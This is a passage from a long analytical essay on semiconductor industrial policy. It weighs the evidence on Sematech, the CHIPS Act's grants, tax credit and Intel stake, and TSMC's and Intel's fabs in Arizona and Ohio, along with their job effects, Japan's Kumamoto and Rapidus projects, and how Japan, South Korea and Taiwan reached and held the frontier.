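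The estimated fall in research spending is compatible with Sematech having succeeded. Its whole budget was about $200 million a year, so if the estimate is right, each dollar of joint research replaced at least $1.50 of research that members would otherwise have paid for separately. But this also implies that the Pentagon was paying for research that firms had good reason to fund themselves.

The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the same data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the table columns for research per dollar of sales and research per dollar of assets, and that one estimate was 100 times too large. After correction, membership made almost no difference to research per dollar of sales when all firms were weighted equally. The cut of about 1.5 points remained only when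 larger firms were given more weight. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making chips.

Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and five more years of data, which made the results less clear. Among large general chip makers, which included every Sematech member in the sample, the estimated long-run effect on members' spending ranged from a rise of 2.3% of sales to a fall of 8.7%, depending on how the firms were weighted. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced members' spending somewhat, and that the model fits the data poorly.

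They also rejected the inference about subsidies. If two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects before starting on a product of their own, splitting the cost of those projects may make both products worth pursuing. Total research then rises even though the companies only shared costs. Whether research spending rose or fell therefore cannot show which account is right, or whether the public money was justified.

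Sematech's members mostly judged it favourably. Intel estimated that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, for dues of about $17 million a year. But members had an interest in keeping the subsidy, so their behaviour after it ended is better evidence. Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement, and members kept paying, at higher levels than before. They evidently found the research worth buying. This also suggests that they no longer needed the subsidy by then, although federal money may have persuaded the 14 rivals to cooperate in the first place.

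### Why the American recovery is hard to credit to Sematech

American chip makers regained ground on Japan in the years after Sematech began, and one member called the consortium "a key ingredient" in the revival. Irwin and Klenow pointed to other changes at the time. The dollar fell sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition, and demand moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were stronger. Profits across the American industry began to recover in 1988, when Sematech had barely started work.

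The firm-level comparisons are also inconclusive. Compared with non-members, members' profits rose by five to seven percentage points as a share of sales, but by only two to five points as a share of assets. Irwin and Klenow found no clear effect on investment, and their productivity estimates were too noisy to interpret. Such comparisons would also miss any benefit that reached both groups, and members could not keep the improved machines to themselves for long.

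Flamm and Wang describe a study of share prices which found that Sematech's technical announcements raised the value of members that also built computers or other systems, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to gain too. If investors judged correctly, the programme helped companies that used chips at least as much as those that sold them.

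Any lead Sematech produced did not stay in the United States. In 1995 it brought in foreign companies to develop tools for twelve-inch wafers, and in 1999 it became International Sematech. By the time Flamm and Wang wrote, five of its 13 members were foreign.

### Whether Japan's support went to winners

American alarm about Japan rested partly on a belief that officials in Tokyo had identified promising industries and steered money into them. Beason and Weinstein (1993), in *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)*, tested this across the economy. They reasoned that picking winners means favouring some sectors over others, so they measured how far each sector's support was above or below the average. Support included cheap loans from the state-owned Japan Development Bank, tax relief, subsidies and protection from imports. They then examined whether sectors with more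 support had faster productivity growth one and five years later.

They found that a disproportionate amount of support went to slow-growing sectors and those where larger scale brought no savings. They found no evidence that the support raised productivity. Pinkovskiy (2008), in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*, explains that support drew labour and capital into the favoured sectors, but those sectors tended to have slower productivity growth. Political influence was a better explanation than promise for who received support.

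Pinkovskiy, then a student at Columbia University, repeated the exercise for the 1990s and again found no reliable link. Tax relief did appear to raise productivity when he left out mining, which had received very large tax breaks. But the effect disappeared once he also left out machinery, a group for which the tax data do not show which branch got the relief.

The sectors in these studies are too broad to isolate the effect of support for chips. Chip making falls under electrical machinery, which grew faster than any other sector in Pinkovskiy's data although it received a slightly below-average share of state loans. A modest research project that transformed memory chips could go unnoticed in such figures. Governments also rescue failing industries, so support would be associated with slow growth even if it helped. Beason and Weinstein's result is therefore evidence against the idea that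 Japan's general system of industrial support explains its growth, but much weaker evidence about the effect of its chip programme.

### The CHIPS Act's grants, tax credit and shares in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 mostly pays for individual companies' factories, whereas American policy in the 1980s paid for research that firms would share. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for building and modernising plants and $11 billion for research, and allowed up to $75 billion in loans. Recipients get the money as they complete agreed stages of a project, and for ten years they may not make certain deals with China.

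*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) reports that companies submitted 692 statements of interest and 92 full applications in the main competition. By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had made 19 awards, worth $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. Intel won the largest grant, $7.9 billion, and TSMC won $6.6 billion plus $5 billion in loans. The department also invited makers of tools and materials to apply, but had finalised no awards to them when the paper was written. Sematech, by contrast, ended up spending more than half its budget on toolmakers.

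The tax credit may cost more than the grants. It originally covered 25% of what a company spent on a qualifying plant, and in July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35% from the end of that year. Companies do not compete for the credit, and the law does not cap the total. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the Act's tax provisions would cost about $24 billion, which implies roughly $96 billion of qualifying investment at the original rate. At 35%, each $100 billion of qualifying investment earns $35 billion in credits, more than five times TSMC's grant. Plants qualify only if construction begins by 31 December 2026.

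In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the US government a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion. The government had already promised Intel this money, as $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel had received another $2.2 billion in grants before the deal. The government took no seat on the board.

The revised agreement dropped the construction milestones on which the unpaid grants had depended. The public now profits if Intel's shares rise, but the government gave up its main way to tie payment to finished fabs. No other recipient is similar enough to Intel to show what would have happened without the deal.

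### Arizona and Ohio in December 2026

TSMC's pledges for its site in Phoenix, Arizona, have grown far faster than its output there.

| Date | Total pledged by TSMC | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | No CHIPS Act yet, though officials were courting TSMC |
| 2024 | $65 billion | Grant, loans and a 25% tax credit |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Threat of chip tariffs |
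| July 2026 | $265 billion | Trade deal with Taiwan and a 35% tax credit |
| 4 December 2026 | $365 billion, described as a potential total | The same, with the tax credit about to close to new projects |

The July figure would pay for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The December figure, one day old as of 5 December, comes from Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026).

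In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Wu and Liu put TSMC's and Intel's combined commitments around Phoenix at about $300 billion. They found that by the end of 2025, five and a half years after TSMC's first announcement, the companies had invested less than a quarter of that, or less than $75 billion.

Two of the fabs were producing by then. TSMC's first, Fab 21, started volume production in the last quarter of 2024, and Intel's Fab 52 followed a year later. TSMC originally planned for Fab 21 to make 20,000 wafers a month, about 1.5% of its worldwide capacity of more than 16 million a year. Intel says its fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, but in mid-2026 it did not expect the share of working chips to reach the industry's usual level until early 2027.

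TSMC's Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips. It opened one generation behind TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which had been making 3-nanometre chips for about two years. It was two generations behind a year later, in late 2025, when TSMC began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. Intel's Fab 52 is closer to the frontier, since it runs the company's newest process, 18A. The clearest American gain in technical rank therefore came from Intel, the company with the weakest finances.

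American production also costs more. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost between 5% and 20% more. Using orders from a decade earlier, Zhuo and Tiew estimated that TSMC's costs in Taiwan were 9.4% lower than they would have been in North America, which is consistent with that range. TSMC told investors in 2025 that its new fabs abroad would reduce its gross margin by two to four percentage points.

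Intel has partly built a site near Columbus, Ohio, but it produces nothing. The company chose the location in January 2022 and promised two fabs that would start production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed completion of the first fab to 2030, and later that year it said it would slow construction further. Intel still described Ohio as "a planned site" in an account of its American operations published around July 2026.

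### Why chips made in Arizona go to Taiwan

An AI accelerator, a chip specialised for AI calculations, is assembled from several pieces of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell has two processor chips, which TSMC makes in volume in Arizona, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy. Each processor chip is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC mounts the processors and memory on a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. This step, which TSMC calls CoWoS, requires much greater precision than ordinary packaging, and in mid-2026 all of TSMC's capacity for it was in Taiwan.

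As a result, TSMC's American fabs were sending every chip they made about 7,000 miles to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. The memory comes from South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and the boards beneath the chips mostly from Japan and Taiwan. Finished accelerators then go into servers, some of them in Texas. An embargo or blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of Blackwell accelerators even though the United States makes their processors.

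Companies have started to fill the gap, but no plant that would do so was due to open before 2028:

| Company | Planned site | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, a packaging specialist | Peoria, Arizona | Early 2028 |
| SK hynix, for HBM | West Lafayette, Indiana | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC | Arizona | Before 2029 |

TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging from Amkor, whose $7 billion project has about $400 million in CHIPS Act funding. If the schedules hold, the first accelerators made and packaged in the United States, with memory also packaged there, will appear around 2028 or 2029. Blackwell will probably be out of production by then. Intel already runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, but it was not among Nvidia's listed manufacturing partners.

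### What the CHIPS Act did for jobs

Jobs were a selling point of the Act, and employment figures come out sooner than evidence on supply security. Erten and colleagues, whose paper was also issued as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2026, used county records from 2015 to early 2025. They compared 149 counties that had chip facilities with counties that had other high-tech employers, and 83 counties that had fabs with counties that had chip facilities but no fab.

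The Act added about 110 chip jobs per county in the first comparison and 180 in the second, a rise of about 12% in both cases. Multiplying either figure by the number of counties gives a national total of roughly 15,000 to 16,000. In 2021, the industry's main lobby had forecast 42,000 new jobs. Erten and colleagues also found gains in construction, but their estimates were too uncertain to show whether the Act affected total county employment and output.

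The main reason for doubt is the timing of the gains. Hiring rose in mid-2021, when the Senate passed a forerunner of the Act, more than three years before the first large awards. Erten and colleagues think firms were anticipating subsidies. Share prices of chip makers with American plants jumped the day after a senator filed the bill, and in July 2021 the foundry company GlobalFoundries announced an expansion in New York alongside the same senator and the Commerce Secretary.

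The rival explanation is that the worldwide chip shortage of those years would have pushed fabs to hire anyway. Erten and colleagues answer that the shortage was already acute in late 2020, so hiring should have risen earlier, and that employment in Canada's small chip industry did not jump. Neither point is decisive. A factory might need five or six months to confirm that higher demand will last and then recruit. National chip employment also fell sharply after July 2024, so part of the gain may not have lasted.

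Another weakness is that the statistics office withholds a county's figure when it might identify a single employer, and the main estimates count those missing figures as zero. When a figure reappears, the county's whole workforce therefore appears to be new. Erten and colleagues checked their results by dropping the missing figures instead.

Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and received the most investment of any county. For each industry, they built a weighted combination of the 40 most similar counties elsewhere, whose employment had tracked Maricopa's before construction began in 2021. They estimate the investment's effect as the gap in employment that opened afterwards.

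Chip-making employment in Maricopa showed no measurable gain. By 2025 it was 7% below the artificial county's, a shortfall of about 1,300 jobs, because Intel cut staff even as TSMC hired more than 3,000 people. Construction gained about 9,700 jobs on average after 2021, and suppliers gained 7,100, most of them in wholesale trade and technical services. Few suppliers had moved production to Arizona, so the fabs imported much of what they needed and local firms sold and serviced it. Several of the supplier estimates are imprecise, and Maricopa's post-pandemic recovery could have differed from its comparison group's for reasons unrelated to chips.

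Wu and Liu divide $14.5 billion in grants to Intel and TSMC by the 26,500 jobs gained by 2025 and get about $550,000 per job, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of public spending found between $22,000 and $125,000 per job. Wu and Liu's estimates are rough. They count Intel's whole grant, although part of it was for Oregon and Ohio, which overstates the cost per job. They count tax credits on only the first $32 billion of investment, which understates it. The most important problem is that they attribute every job to the subsidies, although TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the Act passed. If half of the investment would have happened without the subsidies, the true cost per job is twice as high.

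### Subsidies, tariff threats and AI demand

Verhoogen, one of the three economists who made the county comparisons, told Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that companies "aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". The early hiring is the best evidence for this because it came before the AI boom and the tariff threats of 2025, leaving the chip shortage as the only other serious explanation. But that evidence covers about 15,000 jobs and cannot show whether subsidies led to the hundreds of billions of dollars that TSMC pledged later.

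TSMC had proposed $65 billion of its $365 billion investment by 2024, when it negotiated its grant. The other $300 billion, 82% of the total, came later with no reported increase in the grant, so grants are very unlikely to have been the main cause of that part. The tax credit could have been, since it grows with spending and Congress raised its rate in July 2025, between the first and second of the three $100 billion increases. The Commerce Department credits the July 2026 increase to the trade deal with Taiwan, but it has an obvious interest in doing so.

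Zhuo and Tiew's model offers the only figures that compare subsidies with tariffs. Grants like the CHIPS Act's left their simulated American fab less profitable than the same fab in Taiwan, whereas import tariffs put it $5.9 billion ahead. That gain came mostly from older chips, which American customers could otherwise buy from cheap Asian fabs, so it is weak evidence that tariffs matter more than grants for a chip like Blackwell. The tariff of January 2026 also exempts chips bound for American data centres, Blackwell's main market. If tariffs moved TSMC to build for that market, it was through the threat of harsher ones later.

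Demand for AI chips explains why TSMC wants more fabs but not why it would put them in Arizona, where costs are higher. The company has kept most of its newest capacity in Taiwan. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once the $165 billion plan was complete.

No study has divided the investment among the three causes, so any division is a rough judgement. Subsidies probably explain much of why the first $65 billion went to the United States, and AI demand probably explains most of the size of the later investment. The tariff threat and the tax credit together are the most likely reasons the later investment also went there, but their relative importance is not yet known. Projects begun after 31 December 2026 will not qualify for the credit under current law, which should help separate the two effects.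 If TSMC starts its later Arizona fabs on schedule without the credit, tariffs and customers probably mattered more.

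## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan: how they reached the frontier and how long they stayed

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each started far behind the United States, got heavy help from the state, and came to lead the world in an important kind of chip making. Their histories cover decades, long enough to show whether a lead lasts, whereas evaluations of a subsidy programme seldom follow it for more than a few years. Bown and Wang's lists of the ten largest chip firms by sales show when each country's firms entered the ranking and when Japan's dropped out.

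| Year | Japanese firms in the top ten | South Korean firms | Taiwanese firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | NEC 6th, Hitachi 8th, Toshiba 9th | None | None |
| 1990 | NEC 1st, Toshiba 2nd, Hitachi 4th, Fujitsu 7th, Mitsubishi 8th | None | None |
| 2000 | NEC 3rd, Toshiba 5th, Hitachi 10th | Samsung 2nd, Hyundai 9th | None |
| 2010 | Toshiba 5th, Renesas 6th | Samsung 2nd, SK hynix 7th | TSMC 3rd |
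| 2020 | None | Samsung 2nd, SK hynix 4th | TSMC 3rd |

Rankings like these often leave out companies that made chips only for their own machines, as IBM did in the 1980s, so they understate American strength in the early years. They also count sales in dollars, and the yen rose steeply after 1985, which made Japanese firms look larger in 1990 than they would have at the old exchange rate. Neither flaw is big enough to account for Japan's fall from first, second and fourth place to no place on the list in 30 years.

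### How Japan caught up

Japan's chip industry began with American technology. In the 1950s its firms had just emerged from two decades of isolation, with few foreign contacts and no reputation abroad. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) decided which of them could license foreign technology, and the government guaranteed their payments. According to Goldberg and colleagues, officials forced changes that favoured the Japanese buyer in 40% of the agreements firms submitted.

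MITI also made any foreign company that licensed technology to one Japanese firm offer it to every other Japanese firm that asked (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, *Chips in Japan*, 2025). The rule spread know-how within Japan, where it has to stay for a national subsidy to work. By 1960 Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric were producing semiconductors under American licences and sending researchers to the United States. Japan was by then the largest maker of transistors and had half of the American market for portable radios.

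MITI's most famous measure was the very-large-scale integration (VLSI) project, which it ran from 1976 to 1979 to develop the technology for putting far more transistors on a chip. Five rivals, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba, shared a laboratory in Kanagawa, and the government contributed about $150 million. The laboratory worked on basic problems that every firm faced. Its best-known achievement was in electron beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons.

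Japanese firms were then first to market with the next two generations of DRAM, the 64K and 256K chips. Their share of the world DRAM market rose from about 25% in 1978 to about 80% in 1987. Japan's share of the whole chip market rose from about 25% in 1980 to 48% in 1986, when it passed the United States.

Japan already had a quarter of the DRAM market before the VLSI project ended, so the dates don't fit well with the conclusion of many Americans that the project had caused Japan's rise. The companies also kept their best engineers instead of sending them to the joint laboratory, and they stopped cooperating once they could compete without public money. Negrine and colleagues describe the effect of the project, and of Japanese industrial policy generally in those years, as contested.

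Finance was probably more important. Each new generation of memory chip sold at a high price only briefly before competition drove the price close to cost. A firm had to pay for its next fab out of those brief profits or borrow. Japanese chip makers belonged to *keiretsu*, groups of companies tied to a large bank that lent to members on easy terms, so they could keep building during a slump. Negrine and colleagues say that the American firms Mostek and National Semiconductor had good designs but left the memory business because they could not finance continuous investment.

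Japanese chip makers could also count on buyers, because their parent companies made computers and consumer electronics and the state telephone company, NTT, was expanding its network. If Japan's exports depended on its protected home market, as Baldwin and Krugman's simulation suggests, that protection may have been the largest public contribution, even though the government paid nothing directly for it.

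### The US-Japan agreement of 1986

In 1986 Japan signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement under threat of American tariffs. Japanese firms had to sell certain chips, mainly DRAM, at or above a minimum price in the United States and other countries. The US government set the minimum, and the Japanese government had to enforce it. Japan also agreed to help foreign chip makers, in practice mostly American ones, raise their share of the Japanese market from 10% to 20% by 1992.

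In 1987 American officials judged that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on some Japanese goods, including computers and televisions that contained chips. Bown and Wang note that it was unusual to treat an ally this way, and think Japan's reliance on American military protection helped make it possible.

The price floor stabilised prices, as American chip makers had wanted, but it made memory chips more expensive for American computer makers. Most American chip makers had already moved their investment out of DRAM, so few could gain from the higher price. The opportunity went to companies that the agreement did not bind and that could still enter the market. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from 6% in 1987 to 16% in 1999, and Taiwan's rose from 4.5% in 1989 to 9% in 1999. The agreement therefore weakened Japan's position in memory chips without restoring America's.

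### Why Japan's lead ended

Japan dominated memory for a little over ten years, until South Korea overtook it in DRAM in 1998. Japan took the lead in the overall chip market in 1986 but had lost it by 2000, when Intel was the largest chip maker and Japan's top firm was third. By 2023 Japan had less than 10% of world chip sales.

The agreement explains only part of Japan's decline. Japan's share of the world market peaked at more than half around 1988, two years after the signing, and Korea took another ten years to overtake it in memory. The agreement's price floor also raised what sellers earned on each chip, so at first it may have helped Japanese firms as well as their new competitors. If the floor had been the main cause of the decline, Japanese firms should have done better in logic chips, where it mattered much less, but they did worse.

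The wider economy also hurt Japan's chip makers. In the Plaza Accord of 1985, the major economies agreed to bring down the dollar, and the rising yen made Japanese exports more expensive. When Japan's property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, banks cut back their lending, and chip makers lost the steady credit that had let them outlast American rivals. This account of why they invested less is persuasive but incomplete, because South Korea had its own severe financial crisis in 1997 and its largest memory maker came out of it stronger.

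The market had meanwhile moved away from what Japanese firms did best. They had built very reliable memory for mainframes, which customers kept for years. Personal computers, the main growth market of the 1990s, had short lives, and their makers wanted cheap memory. Micron and the South Korean firms were better at making DRAM small and cheap. Profits also shifted to microprocessors and chip design, while Japan's electronics conglomerates kept producing a wide range of chips instead of specialising. The government pressed them to merge their chip businesses, but some of the merged companies kept operating as if they were separate firms.

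Japanese firms made chips for fabless companies, but they wanted to know a great deal about the products, and the designers feared that a manufacturer that also sold electronics would copy their work. Japan produced few new firms that might have done better. In 2004 it had more than 50 electronics companies with revenue above $1 billion, all founded before 1968. Big companies offered jobs for life, so engineers rarely left to start their own firms.

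Tight credit, a strong yen and Korean competition can explain why Japan lost its lead in memory chips, but only the structure of Japanese industry explains why the country failed to find another lead to replace it. That structure, with its house banks, captive customers and lifelong staff, had also produced the success of the 1980s.

Japan did keep a strong position in a less visible part of the industry, the materials used to make chips. The government paid for a large clean room at Tsukuba, near Tokyo, for research on extreme ultraviolet printing. Canon and Nikon, which make printing machines and might have been expected to benefit, later gave up on the technology. But Japanese materials suppliers learned a lot there and are still essential to the world's most advanced fabs. They include Hoya, which makes masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern), JSR and Tokyo Ohka, which make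 light-sensitive coatings, and the wafer maker Shin-Etsu.

### Kumamoto and Rapidus at the end of 2026

Japan has been trying again since 2021. It allocated about 3.9 trillion yen ($27 billion), or 0.71% of GDP, to chips between 2021 and 2023. Negrine and colleagues call this the highest share among major economies. Much of the money is going to two projects that differ in who owns the fab.

Japan is paying TSMC to build fabs in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, through a joint venture with Sony, Denso and Toyota that TSMC runs. The government promised up to 476 billion yen for the first fab, which went from groundbreaking in April 2022 to opening in February 2024, much faster than TSMC's plant in Arizona. In return, TSMC must keep producing there for the long term and serve Japanese customers first in a shortage. The subsidy therefore gives Japan domestic production and some guarantee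 of supply, but not ownership.

Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Japanese government approved a smaller first fab for TSMC in Kumamoto, making 45,000 wafers a month instead of 55,000 and only at 22 to 28 nanometres. The second fab will make Japan's first 3-nanometre chips instead of the older types in the original plan. It will start production in December 2028, about six years after TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan, and its first phase will produce only 6,000 wafers a month, against 48,000 in the original plan. Its growth after that depends on how much more the government pays.

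The local effects look like those in Arizona. *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion* (Wang, 2026) finds that local companies have won only a limited share of the new spending. A second site can also have the same hazards as the first. An earthquake interrupted production in Kumamoto in the summer of 2026, though TSMC's subsidiary was back to normal by early August, according to *Kumamoto semiconductor production recovers, TSMC's Japan subsidiary returns to normal operations* (Chiang, 2026).

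Rapidus is the riskier project. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, set it up in 2022 as a foundry in Hokkaido. It plans to start at 2 nanometres, although Japan's own production was concentrated in far older chips. By June 2026 the government had provided 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). Okasaka and Nussey's *Analysis-Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) puts the state's backing at $15 billion, 100 times what the VLSI project received, or about 20 times after inflation. The industry ministry wants to buy another 400 billion yen of shares by fiscal 2029, partly to make banks more willing to lend, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

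Customers have been slower to commit than the government. In July 2026 Rapidus had a working prototype and 60 potential customers but no firm high-volume orders, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). An executive at one potential customer told Okasaka and Nussey that the company could not move all its orders to Rapidus, because it could not go back to TSMC if the move failed. Some analysts see room for Rapidus among buyers whose orders are too small for TSMC to prioritize.

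The technology is also behind schedule. *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that the company could make functioning transistors but had trouble combining them into SRAM, the small, fast memory in nearly every processor. A delay followed in early December. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that Rapidus will not mass-produce chips for AI data centres until fiscal 2028 or later. The company still plans to begin making simpler 2-nanometre chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028.

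Rapidus may still succeed, and a government official told Okasaka and Nussey that nobody would know for ten years. But its approach differs from that of Samsung and TSMC, which both began with older technology and worked up to the frontier over many years. Rapidus has to learn to run a fab, master the newest process and find customers all at once, while its competitors are already selling 2-nanometre chips.

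### South Korea: a research institute, cheap credit and American partners

South Korea's government made semiconductors a strategic product in its 1977–1981 plan. Income per head was then $459 a year, about the same as Guatemala's, and the country's electronics firms mostly assembled other companies' parts. The state set up an industrial estate for chips and computers, protected the home market and founded a public laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Goldberg and colleagues report that the government paid for the great majority of the country's chip research through the 1980s. It used its role as the main funder to push the *chaebol*, Korea's family-run conglomerates, into products that needed more design work and earned higher returns.

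The South Korean government used its purchasing power to obtain telephone technology. The communications ministry wanted the country to build its own electronic switching systems, which connect calls, but no private firm would take the risk. As the buyer of the country's telephone equipment, the ministry could press foreign suppliers such as Ericsson of Sweden to share some of their technology and train ETRI's staff. ETRI then designed a system suited to a country with a large rural population. Private firms joined the research and manufactured the system from the beginning.

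Korean companies found most of their foreign chip partners themselves. Samsung, Goldstar (now LG) and Hyundai entered 22 technology alliances between 1983 and 1985, mostly with American firms, and each bought companies in the United States for their engineers and know-how. Micron licensed some of its memory technology to Samsung. Japanese firms shared much less because they correctly expected the Koreans to become competitors. Their caution did little to delay the Koreans, because American firms were willing to sell.

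The South Korean government also gave Samsung and Hyundai subsidised credit. As with bank loans in Japan, this mattered because memory makers must keep building when prices are low to have the next generation of chips ready when prices recover. Samsung kept investing through the memory slump of the mid-1980s while losing money. In the 1990s South Korean firms greatly increased their spending on equipment just as Japanese firms were running short of cash.

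After the 1997 financial crisis, the South Korean state pushed the weaker memory makers to merge into what is now SK hynix. Micron complained that Korean support was unfair and won import duties on Korean memory in the United States, Japan and the European Union. By the early 2000s four companies dominated the memory market, and three of them, Samsung, Hynix and Germany's Infineon, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2004 and 2005 to fixing prices. South Korea had gained the kind of profits that strategic trade theory predicts, but some of them came from illegal price fixing.

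South Korea has led in memory for about 28 years, and its lead now includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked DRAM. SK hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, and South Korean firms make most of it today. Accumulated know-how seems unlikely to explain the lead, since Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory rarely lowered costs in the next. Their data end in 1992, however, and the industry's later consolidation suggests a different reason. Only three large DRAM makers are left, and a newcomer would have to finance several loss-making generations to catch up.

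### What Lane's study of the 1970s covers

The best statistical evidence on South Korean industrial policy comes from *Manufacturing Revolutions*, a 2025 study by the economist Nathan Lane, one of Goldberg's co-authors. Lane examined the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979, in which the government steered cheap loans and other favours to industries such as steel, shipbuilding, machinery, chemicals and electronics. The policy ended abruptly after President Park Chung-hee was assassinated, so Lane could compare favoured industries with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive.

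The favoured industries grew faster and became more successful exporters than the others, and they kept their gains after the support ended. Industries that bought their products also gained. This is among the strongest evidence that temporary support can have lasting effects, because it compares industries that got help with industries that did not.

The study provides little evidence about chips in particular, because it treats electronics as one broad group and the drive ended before Samsung began its big push into memory in 1983. Comparing industries within one country also cannot show whether any of them would come to lead the world. South Korea could have ended up with a larger electronics industry that still trailed Japan's. The study supports the idea that the drive left behind companies, engineers and suppliers that chip making could later draw on, but does not test it.

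### Taiwan: a state laboratory and a new kind of company

Most Taiwanese companies were small or medium-sized, and there were no conglomerates that could afford to risk investing in chips, so the state took the risk. In the mid-1970s a new public research centre, later reorganised as the Electronics Research and Service Organization (ERSO), licensed technology from RCA, an American electronics company, and built a pilot plant. RCA also trained Taiwanese engineers. ERSO gradually added chip design and mask making, and by the 1980s it was working on chips with more than 100,000 components.

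The government then transferred this technology to the private sector through licences and new companies. The laboratory spun off United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. The state offered investors an industrial park, cheap loans and land, tax breaks and faster write-offs for research equipment. It also put $100 million into TSMC's first foundry, which would make chips designed by the Dutch firm Philips and others.

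TSMC's charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name. Fabless companies could therefore give TSMC their designs without worrying that a competitor would see them, a concern that kept them away from Japanese manufacturers. For this reason, many people credit TSMC's success to its business model rather than to state funding.

UMC offers a partial test of whether subsidies or the pure-foundry model explains TSMC's success. It came from the same laboratory as TSMC and had the same kinds of help, but for its first 15 years it designed and sold its own chips. It became a pure foundry in the mid-1990s but never caught up, so neither subsidies nor the model alone was decisive. Being first with the model probably mattered more than the model itself, because by the time UMC switched, TSMC had the customers, and with them the volume that lowers costs and pays for the next fab.

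There is a stronger case that the subsidy helped the foundry be first, since that took money. In 1987 there were few fabless companies, and a foundry had to build an expensive plant before it had many customers, so private investors had reason to hesitate. The state's $100 million looks cheap because the foundry succeeded, but it might have failed. Timing also helped. Better software was making it easier for small firms to design chips without owning a factory, and a 1995 World Trade Organization agreement made it safer to send designs abroad by strengthening the protection of patents and trade secrets.

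Taiwan is the clearest case of a lead that has outlasted its subsidy. TSMC was the largest foundry almost from the start, and by 2010 it was the third-largest chip firm of any kind. But Intel had the better manufacturing process for most of TSMC's first 30 years and lost that advantage only in the late 2010s. Taiwanese officials in 1987 could not have planned for today's near-monopoly on leading-edge chips. The state bought an early place in a business that later became much more important than anyone expected.

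### Foreign technology and its terms

Besides making chip production profitable, officials in all three governments helped to find foreign technology, bargained over its price, and taught it to local firms. All three governments drew back as their industries matured, and one historian quoted by Goldberg and colleagues describes the state changing from "father to friend". All three countries entered the industry using foreign technology. Japan bought American licences, South Korea's firms formed alliances with American companies, and Taiwan's laboratory learned from RCA.

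Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had access to American technology partly because of decisions in Washington. American antitrust policy encouraged companies to license it, and the companies often welcomed the income. All three governments were also American allies in the Cold War. Goldberg and colleagues find it hard to imagine similar success without that access. If they are right, a follower's prospects depend heavily on whether a country or company ahead of it has a reason to help.

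A lead built on know-how lasts only as long as everyone who has the know-how refuses to sell it, which is a problem for any government hoping to keep one. American firms taught Japanese firms and then Korean firms, and both later took markets from the Americans. Japanese firms held back from teaching the Koreans but lost the memory market anyway, because American firms did not hold back.

### What three successes cannot prove

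Historians study Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because their chip industries succeeded. Studying successes can help identify what catching up requires. If every country that caught up had foreign technology, then foreign technology may well be a requirement. But successes alone cannot show that a policy works. Suppose 12 governments had each founded a research institute, lent cheaply to chip makers and built an industrial park, and three of their industries had reached the frontier. Someone who studied only those three would find the same policies in every success, even though the policies had failed in the other nine countries.

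The finding about foreign technology also has a weakness. American firms licensed widely in the decades after the Second World War, so almost any country with a chip industry would have had some foreign technology, whether or not it was essential. Testing the claim requires a case in which a government spent heavily but could not get the technology. China comes closest, although it did obtain a good deal.

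The successes of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are not independent evidence for industrial policy, because they partly reflect the same favourable period. They took place within a few decades of one another, under the same American alliance system and with the United States as a main export market. South Korea and Taiwan also gained from the restrictions that Washington had put on Japan.

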